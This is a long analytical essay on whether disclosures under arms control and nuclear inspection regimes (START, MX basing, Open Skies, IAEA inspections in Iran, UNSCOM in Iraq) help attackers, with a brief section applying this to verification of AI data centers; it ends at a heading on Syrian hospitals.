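Submarines needed simpler rules. Satellites could count them in port, and START I banned underground docks that would have hidden them there. Neither country had to disclose its submarines' exact positions at sea. Under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, which appears in the State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents*, a country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date of a test launch and the area where the missile will fall. Even then, it may describe the submarine's location simply as a particular sea or a quarter of an ocean.

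### A shell game with MX missiles

The United States had earlier tried to let its rival count missiles on land without learning where they were. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) explains that engineers had expected since the mid-1960s that fixed missiles would become vulnerable. The military had spent years looking for a better way to base them. In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced his basing plan for the new MX missile. Crews would move 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. Dummies would fill the other shelters so that a watcher could not tell which ones held missiles.

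The plan had to satisfy SALT II as well as confuse an attacker. Soviet satellites would see 4,600 shelters, and Moscow would want proof that they did not hold 4,600 missiles. The designers therefore had to let the Soviets count the missiles without learning where each one was hidden. Crews would assemble each missile in the open, where a satellite could see it, and take it along a special road into its own group of shelters. They would then close the road with a barrier that they could not remove quickly or secretly. Occasionally they would uncover openings in the shelter roofs so that satellites could check for extra missiles, and afterwards they could shuffle the real one among the shelters again.

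The missiles' survival depended heavily on hiding which shelters they were in. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 warheads, each certain to destroy one shelter. If it picks 1,000 of the 4,600 shelters at random, it will destroy on average about 43 of the 200 missiles. If it knows which shelters are occupied, it needs only 200 warheads to destroy all the missiles. Knowing the total number of missiles does not help it choose among the shelters, so the United States could disclose that number and still protect the force.

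The scheme had two weaknesses. First, it worked only while the Soviet Union had too few warheads to attack every shelter, so it depended on the same arms control that complicated it. Second, a spy who obtained the full list of occupied shelters, or a sensor that could distinguish a missile from a dummy, would have exposed all 200 missiles at once. President Ronald Reagan dropped the plan in October 1981, after fierce opposition in both states, so its secrecy was never tested. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

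### The dispute over Open Skies in 2020

Eisenhower's idea of mutual overflights returned in the Treaty on Open Skies, which members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed in 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. A member could fly an unarmed plane over another's territory at 72 hours' notice, with the host's officials on board. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, which is good enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could buy copies of the pictures.

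On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and of refusing a flight over a large military exercise. He also made a charge similar to Khrushchev's, that Russia appeared to be using images from treaty flights to support a new doctrine of targeting critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons.

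American officers had raised similar worries before. In 2016, when Russia wanted to use new digital cameras, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the flights gave Russia valuable basic intelligence on American bases, ports and other infrastructure. Other officials in the same administration thought the flights added only a little to what Russia learned by other means.

Defenders of the treaty relied mainly on that second view. Commercial satellites had offered pictures at about the same resolution since 2014, and Russia had its own spy satellites. A country also cannot veto what satellites photograph on its territory, whereas American escorts on a Russian plane knew its route and could see what interested the visitors. But a plane can fly under clouds and photograph a long strip of territory from a chosen angle, and in 2020 Russia had fewer good imaging satellites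 than the United States.

The published evidence for the charge was thin. Pompeo's announcement did not include a Russian target list, an intercepted order or a military plan containing an overflight picture, and his word "appears" suggests an inference. The government may have had secret evidence that would have been hard to release without revealing its sources. A group of European governments said they shared some American concerns about Russian compliance but regretted the decision and still found the treaty useful. Russia's large-scale missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system from October 2022 fit the doctrine Pompeo described, but they do not show that pictures from Open Skies flights helped.

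Both sides could have been partly right. Russian planners probably used the photographs, as any military staff would. But to justify leaving, there also had to be some reason to think Russia could attack a power station or port better with those pictures than with the ones it could buy. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, and the remaining members have continued without them.

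### What remains after New START

START I expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and kept the main elements: a detailed database with six-monthly updates, notices of changes, identification numbers and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States soon responded by withholding its own data and most notices. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it, almost three years after the exchange of detailed data had ended.

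Some older, more modest agreements do not depend on New START. The 1988 agreement on missile launches has no expiry date, and neither does a 1989 agreement that requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year. Either government can end these agreements with 12 months' written notice. When Russia suspended New START, both it and the United States said they would keep sending launch notices. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carry the messages, also operate under a separate 1987 agreement.

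The agreements that outlasted New START give a rival warning but hardly any help with targeting. A launch notice prevents a test from being mistaken for an attack, and it is out of date within days. The notices may have been easier to continue for that reason when relations collapsed, although they also take little effort and do not limit anyone's forces.

Neither government can take back the lists it has already handed over. A silo's coordinates are still correct decades later, while a mobile missile's location may be wrong within hours. A government that expects an agreement to fail one day should therefore be more careful about disclosing facts that stay true, unless its rival already knows them.

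### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

A large AI data center is about as visible as a silo, so disclosing its address meets the condition of visibility, but disclosing the dates of a training run or the names of the people in charge does not. Finding a silo by satellite revealed what mattered, whereas the most important thing about a data center is the work inside it.

An equivalent of the submarine is harder to find. Developers can keep copies of an unfinished model in several places, so they can lose a building without losing the work, but they still need chips to continue. Suppose a run has 60 days left on 100,000 chips when an attack destroys the site, and the company can find only 40,000 similar chips elsewhere. If it restarts from a recent copy, the run will take another 150 days, so an attacker that wanted to delay its rival by three months would have succeeded.

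Unlike a surviving copy of a model, a surviving submarine can also punish the attacker. A country whose models were attacked would need other forces to retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear submarines, which presumably make a missile strike on either country's data centers very risky. The submarines do much less to deter a saboteur who quietly corrupts a training run, because few people would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for that, and the victim might not know whom to blame.

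A program could try to create the equivalent of a submarine by keeping a reserve of chips at undisclosed sites. Each superpower accepted that the other would hide submarines at sea, and could count them in port. But inspectors under the proposed AI treaties would be looking for hidden reserves of chips, and a rival that discovered one would probably take it as evidence of cheating. The MX plan suggests a compromise in which inspectors know how many chips there are but not which site is doing the decisive work. This may be harder to conceal with chips than with missiles, because concrete shelters look alike whatever is in them, while a site's power use may reveal that it is in the middle of a large run.

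An exchange between the United States and China would also be less equal than the one in 1991, since American companies have considerably more computing power. In 1955 the weaker side refused to trade lists, but with AI the leader may refuse. If the leader is close to the AGI threshold and its rival is not, the leader would give its rival a list of the sites most worth attacking and receive a list of sites it has little reason to sabotage.

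## Did information held by the IAEA help the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists?

START I listed silos, bases and factories, but it did not require either superpower to say who designed its missiles. Some proposed AI agreements would go further by having inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) investigation of Iran's nuclear program. More than a dozen scientists linked to that program have died in attacks, most of them during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. Iran accuses the IAEA of giving the scientists' names to their killers. The IAEA denies this, and Iran has published no proof.

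### What inspectors learn and whom they may tell

The IAEA, an organization in Vienna with about 180 member states, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Iran accepted these checks, known as safeguards, in an agreement that took effect in 1974. Iran has to declare the design of each nuclear plant and the amount of material there. Inspectors visit to measure the material, take samples and maintain seals and cameras. For several years Iran also applied an additional protocol, which let inspectors ask about research and enter more buildings.

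IAEA inspectors know plants and materials in detail but learn much less about people. They meet the managers and engineers of the plants they visit, and when the Agency investigates suspected weapons work, it asks to interview particular scientists. It does not need to know where those scientists live or how they travel to work.

The safeguards agreement forbids the Agency to pass confidential information to any state, organization or person. It makes an exception for the Agency's Board of Governors, which may receive specific details that it needs to judge whether a country is complying. The Board has 35 member states, always including the United States. The Agency also circulates its regular reports on Iran to its other members, including Israel. The rules therefore allow the two countries most likely to attack Iran's nuclear plants to receive much information about them.

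Foreign governments also give information to the Agency. Its best-known report on Iran, issued in November 2011, used material from more than ten member states. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* says that the Agency uses all the relevant information it has but takes none of it at face value. A scientist's name in the Agency's files may therefore have come from a foreign intelligence service.

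### Iran's accusations

Iran's intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, said on state television in December 2010 that some of the IAEA's inspectors were spies. He gave no names or details, according to Gulf News' *Iran says UN agency sending spies, not inspectors*. The idea was not absurd, since UN inspections in Iraq had provided cover for espionage in the 1990s. Five days before Moslehi spoke, a bomb in Tehran had killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari, and a separate attack had wounded his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani.

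At a conference in Tehran in October 2011, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iranian investigators had found that the IAEA gave Israel the names of nuclear scientists, which enabled Israel to kill them. Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* mentions no evidence from that investigation.

The Agency's report of 8 November 2011 described suspected weapons research in Iran. Ten days later Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the Agency, wrote to its director general, Yukiya Amano, that publishing scientists' names had broken the Agency's rules and made the scientists targets for Israeli and American intelligence. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports that the Agency declined to comment on whether it had put anyone at risk. Associated Press's *Iran* describes Soltanieh's complaint as being about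 "security leaks", but his letter concerned names in a report that the Agency had issued openly to its members.

On 11 January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Iranian media said he had recently met IAEA inspectors. Iran's mission to the United Nations said it strongly suspected that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including sanctions lists and IAEA interviews with scientists.

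Amano eventually asked for evidence that the Agency had any part in the killings. In 2015 a manager at Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, said he was stunned by the request and sent Amano a book that Fars had published, *Fire at Knowledge*. According to The Tower, *Fire at Knowledge* argued that the Agency had handled confidential data so carelessly that Iran's enemies obtained scientists' names and personal details. Carelessness is a lesser charge than Ahmadinejad's, because it does not imply that anyone at the Agency wanted the scientists dead.

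The best-known victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's weapons research. Attackers shot him near Tehran on 27 November 2020. Iran Daily, a state newspaper, complains that Rafael Grossi, who succeeded Amano in 2019, refused to condemn the killing. That is an accusation of bias and has no bearing on whether the Agency supplied information.

The charge about names returned on 10 June 2025, when Fars, citing an Iranian intelligence source, claimed that documents taken from Israel showed the Agency passing on Tehran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who were later killed, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. Iranian media published the first documents two days later. One was a request from Israel's envoy, Merav Zafary-Odiz, for an immediate meeting with Grossi on 10 May 2016, Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel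 collaboration* (2025) reported. Another appears to be a planning memo for an academic panel at the University of Washington, according to Ynet News' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents. An Israeli newspaper is hardly neutral, but the published items do seem weak. In 2016 Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and ambassadors routinely meet each other. Iran also had good reason to publish its best evidence that week, because the Agency's Board was about to vote on whether Iran had broken its obligations. It published signs of contact, but no list of names and no confidential Iranian letter that Israel had obtained.

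In September 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, displayed more material. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* describes photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, which Khatib cited as proof that Israel had spied on the Agency. If Israel did spy on the Agency, it might have taken information without the Agency's consent. But spying fits badly with the claim that Grossi was handing the information over, because Israel would have had less need to spy on a willing helper.

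Khatib also said that Iran had obtained the names and addresses of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, and had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli military sites, some of which they struck in the June war. If that is true, Iran gathered the kind of targeting information that it accuses Israel of getting through the IAEA, and did so without inspectors.

Grossi said in October 2025 that he "vigorously" rejected the accusation of aiding the attacks. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports his argument that nobody could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action. That argument addresses a separate charge, that the Board's vote of 12 June gave Israel a pretext to attack the next day. On the scientists' names, Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, which is sympathetic to Iran, records both the continuing accusation that the Agency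 leaked information used to target scientists and Grossi's denial.

### Did the Agency publish the names?

Iranian officials have treated three claims as one: that the IAEA published scientists' names, that it leaked them, and that a leak made a killing possible. Each claim needs different evidence. The first is the easiest to check because it depends mainly on dates.

News reports disagree about the dates of some of the killings. Radio Zamaneh says that Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist, died in December 2009 and Shahriari in December 2010. But Kreider and Momtaz date Alimohammadi's death to January 2010, and Gulf News reported on the first weekend of December 2010 that Shahriari had died the previous Monday, 29 November. Radio Zamaneh's error may come from converting dates from the Iranian calendar, whose months begin around the 21st or 22nd of Western ones.

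| Scientist | Death | Relation to the report of 8 November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Ardeshir Hassanpour | January 2007, cause disputed | Almost five years earlier |
| Masoud Alimohammadi | 12 January 2010, bomb | 22 months earlier |
| Majid Shahriari | 29 November 2010, bomb | 11 months earlier |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | 23 July 2011, shooting | 15 weeks earlier |
| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | 11 January 2012, bomb | Two months later |
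| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | 27 November 2020, shooting | Nine years later |

Some of these deaths may not belong on the list. Iranian authorities attributed Hassanpour's death to a gas leak, while the American intelligence firm Stratfor blamed Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Kreider and Momtaz cite an unconfirmed report that Rezaeinejad was developing a nuclear detonator, but Radio Zamaneh describes him as an electronics student with no part in the program. Nobody has officially claimed responsibility for the early attacks. A former American intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that Israelis would just smile when asked about them.

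The November 2011 report cannot have contributed to the four deaths that came before it. It named one scientist, Fakhrizadeh, and referred to researchers at three universities without naming them. It did not mention Ahmadi Roshan, who died two months later. Soltanieh said the Agency had published several names, but it had published only one.

Fakhrizadeh's name was also public by then. In March 2007 the UN Security Council had put him and Abbasi-Davani on a public sanctions list, with a note that Iran had refused to let the Agency interview Fakhrizadeh. Iran's complaint about publicity therefore applies better to the Council than to the Agency, though the note did reveal which man the Agency wanted to question. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed documents that Israeli agents had stolen from an archive in Tehran, and told viewers to remember Fakhrizadeh's name.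 By 2020 a nine-year-old reference to him in an IAEA report added nothing to what Israel knew.

### Did the Agency leak names?

Confidential IAEA documents do reach outsiders. On 13 November 2026 the Agency circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026), an Associated Press article, described the report's contents the same day. Two days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that Western media repeatedly obtain such reports before their release. Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) quotes him as blaming American and European pressure. But any of the governments that receive the reports could be leaking them.

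At least one scientist's name got out. Asghar Hashemitabar worked on detonations for Iran's defense ministry. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that tracks nuclear programs, cites a December 2011 Associated Press story about him. The story said that Iran had identified him to the IAEA as a member of its nuclear program but would not let inspectors question him. The reporter's source was evidently someone who knew about Iran's exchanges with the IAEA, and could have been an IAEA official, a diplomat from a member state or an Iranian.

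Hashemitabar died in the June 2025 war, more than 13 years after the story, and the United States had put him on a public sanctions list in March 2019. His case is therefore very poor evidence that the disclosure led to his death, though it is good evidence that names known to the Agency do not always stay confidential.

The case of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who also died in the 2025 war, is similar, but it suggests that the Agency's information wasn't needed to identify him. In April 2012 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* described his part in an alleged test of a bomb component and reported that the Agency knew who he was. It attributed its account to intelligence sources, so a foreign service already had his name.

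None of this shows that the Agency gave Israel a list of scientists, but it makes Iran's milder complaint, that the Agency handled information carelessly, fairly plausible. Vienna has many diplomats from governments hostile to Iran, and the Agency's offices are an obvious target for spies.

### Did a leak make a killing possible?

Ahmadi Roshan's death best fits Iran's theory. He was not famous or on a UN sanctions list, and if the Iranian reports are correct, inspectors had met him shortly before he died. But hundreds of people at Natanz would have known him too, and Israel had other ways to learn about the plant. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment that safeguards inspections do not collect. A meeting with inspectors shows only that the Agency could have revealed his name.

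The 2025 killings were on a much larger scale. The Institute for Science and International Security counts 19 dead, 11 of whom appear on a list published by the Israeli military. It found the other eight names in Iranian media, and some of those eight people may not have been targets. One was a specialist in AI who died after an explosion across the street from his home, and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Accounts differ on whether a third was an engineer or a scholar of international relations. In PBS's *Strike on Iran*, a *Washington Post* reporter says her team could at first confirm the deaths of only about five of the people named.

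For the 11 on Israel's list, the Institute's study describes many sources other than the IAEA:

- Abbasi-Davani had been on the UN sanctions list since 2007.
- The United States had imposed sanctions on seven of the 11, most of them in 2019, and usually published a description of their work.
- Documents from the archive stolen in 2018 place several of them in the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons effort of the early 2000s, and record what some said at its meetings.
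- Ten held university posts, and many published research under their own names. Three of the four without American sanctions had written papers with Shahriari.

Much of this comes from governments that wanted to stop Iran's program, and Iran says it never sought a bomb. But even if the allegations about the men's work are wrong, the documents show that Israel and the United States had linked the men to weapons research before the war, using mostly their own sources.

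The attackers also needed more than names. Abbasi-Davani died in the building where another of the 11, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, lived. To strike scientists at home on the first night of a war, an attacker has to know their current addresses. Safeguards inspectors don't collect home addresses, but Israel had an extensive network of informants in Iran.

The cases of the eight less prominent victims are a better place to look for a secret source, since the Institute found very little public information about them. If one of them was known outside Iran only through the IAEA, that would strongly support the accusation. Iran has produced no such case, and Israeli espionage could explain the eight deaths just as well.

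The Agency named Fakhrizadeh in 2011, and some of its confidential information has reached outsiders. Israeli intelligence may plausibly have obtained information about scientists from the Agency, perhaps by theft, and combined it with what it already had. Nothing published so far supports the claim that the Agency knowingly supplied a list or that any of the deaths depended on its information.

### How an inspection report shows an attacker its results

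Iran's argument is stronger when it is about buildings and machines. A state that sabotages a closed plant may not know whether the attack worked, and inspectors who count the equipment afterwards can show whether it did.

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the clearest example. The worm made the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 but could not see inside the plant. The IAEA's regular reports gave the number of centrifuges Iran had installed and how many were in use. The number in use fell from 4,920 in mid-2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, although Iran had been installing more.

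In December 2010 analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security compared the Agency's reports with what was known of Stuxnet's code. The reports indicated that Iran had taken out about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The code dealt with groups of 164 machines, the arrangement used at Natanz. The analysts concluded that the worm might well have caused the damage, but they could not be sure because Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. In February 2011 *The Washington Post* reported that the Agency's cameras had recorded workers removing the broken machines and bringing in hundreds of new ones.

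Whoever launched Stuxnet could learn from the IAEA's reports that it had probably worked and that the plant had recovered within months. The attackers may already have known this from their own spies, in which case they learned little from the reports. But every member state had access to the figures, and outside analysts used them successfully. Iran objected at the time. According to Gulf News, it held that the IAEA should inspect the plants but not reveal how many centrifuges or how much uranium they contained.

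That would make safeguards nearly useless to other governments, which want to know those things. If the Agency reported only that Iran was complying, they would have to trust its judgment, and without figures they could not tell from its reports how quickly Iran might build a bomb.

In September 2012 Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 attack and become head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the Agency's General Conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the Agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, on 17 August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. He suggested that they had come to see the damage, and asked who else could have got into the plant so soon. The timing is suggestive, but inspectors request unannounced visits at short notice by design, and he offered no other evidence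 linking them to the explosion.

During the 2025 war, the Agency reported damage almost as it happened. On 13 June, the first day, IAEA's *Statement on the Situation in Iran* reported that, according to the Iranian authorities, Natanz had been hit but Isfahan and Fordow had not. Over the following week, the Agency described damage at sites in Arak, Isfahan, Natanz and Tehran, according to IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). It had good reason to report the damage, because bombing a nuclear plant can release radiation and people nearby needed to know whether they were in danger. The statements probably helped Israel very little, since it could see most of the damage above ground with its own aircraft and satellites.

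In late October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the Agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged plants since June 2025. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) noted that this undercut President Trump's case for the war he had begun in February. Grossi's statement showed an attacker that its bombs had done lasting damage, but it was also public evidence that there was little reason to bomb again. Because inspectors had no access to the sites, the Agency must have relied largely on satellite images, which the American government also has.

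Inspectors inside the damaged plants would learn much more, including which underground halls had collapsed and what equipment still worked. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November 2026 that the Agency probably wanted access so it could judge how well American weapons had performed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He offered no evidence of that motive, but the Agency's findings could be used to judge the weapons even if it had a different reason for seeking access.

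### How Iran shut the inspectors out

Iran had been reducing inspections long before the war, often for reasons that had little to do with killings. After Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the additional protocol unless the United States lifted sanctions, and the government stopped applying it in February 2021. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the Agency's enrichment specialists. Grossi said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. He called it disproportionate and unprecedented, although the safeguards agreement lets a country reject individual inspectors.

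The attacks of June 2025 turned a gradual reduction into a near-total one. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and the president approved the decision a week later (UN News, 2025). Some Iranians demanded Grossi's arrest and execution. Iran's UN ambassador rejected those calls but said the Agency had failed to do its job, according to Mahoning Matters' *Nations decry Iranian threat against IAEA general director*. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety (IAEA, 2025).

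Inspectors later returned to undamaged sites. Iran's Supreme National Security Council had to approve each visit and wanted guarantees for the safety of sites and staff, according to The Media Line's *Iran and IAEA Seal Cairo Understanding To Restart Inspections*. The Cairo agreement, signed in September 2025, was supposed to restore wider access. By November the Agency had carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at the bombed plants, Kayhan Life's *IAEA says Iran must seriously improve nuclear cooperation* reported. The Board then passed a resolution demanding full cooperation and information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran responded by canceling the agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

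The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In August Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organization, said they could not visit the bombed sites until there was an agreed procedure for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

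Iran set out its objections most fully in November. In a note published by the state broadcaster IRIB, its mission in Vienna argued that the United States would inevitably learn what inspectors found because it sits on the Board, and that there was no firm guarantee it would not use the information for more attacks. The mission also pointed out that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told the Board that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while having to give detailed information about its sites on the other. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reported that Iran would consider each request for a visit separately and review which inspectors it admitted.

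These fears had a basis in what the American government was doing. It had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* reports that Trump said on 1 November that he still had "one or two sites" to deal with, including an underground complex known as Pickaxe Mountain. The reward also suggests that Washington lacked information it wanted, which would be unlikely if the Agency had been passing on everything.

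The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Their joint statement, reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, stressed that inspectors had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. The Agency last measured the stock at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60%, and thinks it could yield up to ten weapons if enriched further. Russia and China sided with Iran and said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats stopped and Iran received credible guarantees.

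The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that transparency is the surest protection against attack. The evidence for this is mixed. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow even though both were declared plants that inspectors visited regularly. But inspectors had also reported that Iran was enriching uranium close to weapons grade there, and openness could not reassure anyone when the stockpile itself was the cause of alarm.

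### Why an unproven suspicion was enough

A new enrichment plant near Isfahan shows how hard the choice has become. Iran told the Agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors canceled a visit planned for 13 June, the day the Israeli attack began. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that 17 months later the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

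In March 2026, Grossi said that the plant was underground and that inspectors had never visited it. Iran's mission called his comments "deeply troubling", according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. The mission also accused him of breaking the safeguards agreement by revealing where Iran kept its nuclear materials, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi’s remarks as violation of safeguards deal*. He had revealed very little about this plant because he knew very little. He would learn its location, depth and contents from an inspection.

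For a government in Iran's position, the expected danger of answering an inspector's question is *l* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *l* is the probability that the answer will reach an attacker and *p*₁ − *p*₀ is how much it would raise the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of destroying the uranium stockpile now and would have an 80% chance if it knew where the stockpile was. Even if Iran thought there was only a 10% chance of a leak, telling the Agency the location would raise the attacker's chance of success by 6 percentage points. An attacker would gain almost nothing from a report on Bushehr, because it is a large, well-known power station that runs on Russian fuel. That may be part of the reason Iran still lets inspectors in there.

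Iran does not need proof of past leaks to reason this way. For anything the Agency has to report to its Board, *l* is close to 1 even if no official in Vienna leaks anything. Nor can the Agency remove doubt about the information it doesn't have to report, since it would have to show that nothing had ever leaked from its staff, computers or member governments.

The suspicion is also convenient for a government that would like fewer inspections anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Iran's refusal comes from fear. Iran's conditions have not always addressed the danger it describes. By early December 2026, Eslami was saying that the Agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, but a condemnation would not stop the Agency's findings from reaching the United States.

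## What happened when other listed or inspected sites faced an attacker?

Iran has not shown that information from inspectors reached the people who attacked it. In Iraq, such information did reach a government that later bombed the country. In January 1999, less than three weeks after the bombing, American officials acknowledged that the United States had collected intelligence through UN weapons inspectors. Other disclosures had different purposes and results. Aid organizations in Syria gave the UN the coordinates of hospitals to protect them, and India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January. North Korea refused to supply a list.

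### Iraq: searching for weapons among the bodyguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Iraq had to declare its weapons and factories, and UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere to check. But UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed experts, equipment and a U-2 spy plane from member governments, above all the United States, which was also the country most likely to bomb Iraq.

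Iraq hid parts of its weapons programs and secretly destroyed many of the weapons, so it could not prove they were gone. An American inspector, Scott Ritter, began to investigate the people who did the hiding. They belonged to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected President Saddam Hussein. To find out who had moved a crate of documents, inspectors had to study these units' buildings, communications and chain of command. Someone planning a coup or an assassination would have wanted the same information. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan site that drew on American press reports, US intelligence agencies gave UNSCOM equipment to listen to the two units' secret communications.

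Saddam obstructed these inspections. Iraqi records captured in 2003 support the explanation that, in the late 1990s, he did so to protect the people who guarded him. In June 1996, the same month that inspectors were demanding entry to guard sites, his security services broke up a coup plot backed by the CIA. By early 1998 Iraqi eavesdroppers had also learned that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. The more usual explanation, given that the American invasion of 2003 uncovered no stockpiles of weapons, is that Saddam wanted his enemies to believe he might still have them.

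Iraq also disliked inspections because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion. But fear of attack better explains why many of the worst confrontations happened at barracks and palaces, while routine monitoring of factories caused much less trouble. A new UN team that arrived in November 2002 did not pursue Saddam's guards in the same way, and Iraq obstructed it much less, though by then Iraq also faced imminent invasion. Saddam's earlier obstruction may have kept his guards safer, but it also convinced foreign governments that he was hiding weapons.

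On 15 December 1998, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The next evening, American and British forces began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. Its stated purpose was to weaken Iraq's weapons programs and its ability to threaten its neighbors, but the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's targets included security forces, presidential palaces and the Republican Guard, and no suspected chemical or biological production sites. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) lists Saddam Hussein's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad among the principal targets on the first evening. The barracks of the Special Republican Guard were another target. *Iraq Bombings* (Marshall and Buncombe, 1998) reports that experts thought the two governments were trying to threaten the regime itself.

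The bombers thus attacked some of the organizations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Press reports from the time suggest that UNSCOM's findings guided them, though the overlap alone doesn't prove it. During the attack, the Los Angeles Times wrote that the Pentagon had "a pile of information" from UNSCOM's work (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 1998). The following week, The Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that seven years of intelligence on Iraq had allowed American officials to choose their targets more precisely. Part of that intelligence must have come from satellites, defectors and ordinary eavesdropping. The United States did not need UNSCOM to find prominent buildings such as the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, which American missiles had hit in June 1993, well before Ritter's search. UNSCOM could add more about who used the less prominent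 buildings and how the guards worked together.

President Bill Clinton would very likely have bombed Iraq in December 1998 whatever UNSCOM had learned about the guards, although he might have bombed different buildings. He had ordered strikes in November and called them off at the last moment, when Iraq promised to cooperate. A few weeks before that, he had signed a law that made Saddam's removal official policy. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the December operation, said it had significantly damaged 85% of its targets, according to the Acronym Institute. Saddam still kept power until 2003 and kept inspectors out for almost four years.

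### Syria: hospitals on a list meant to protect them

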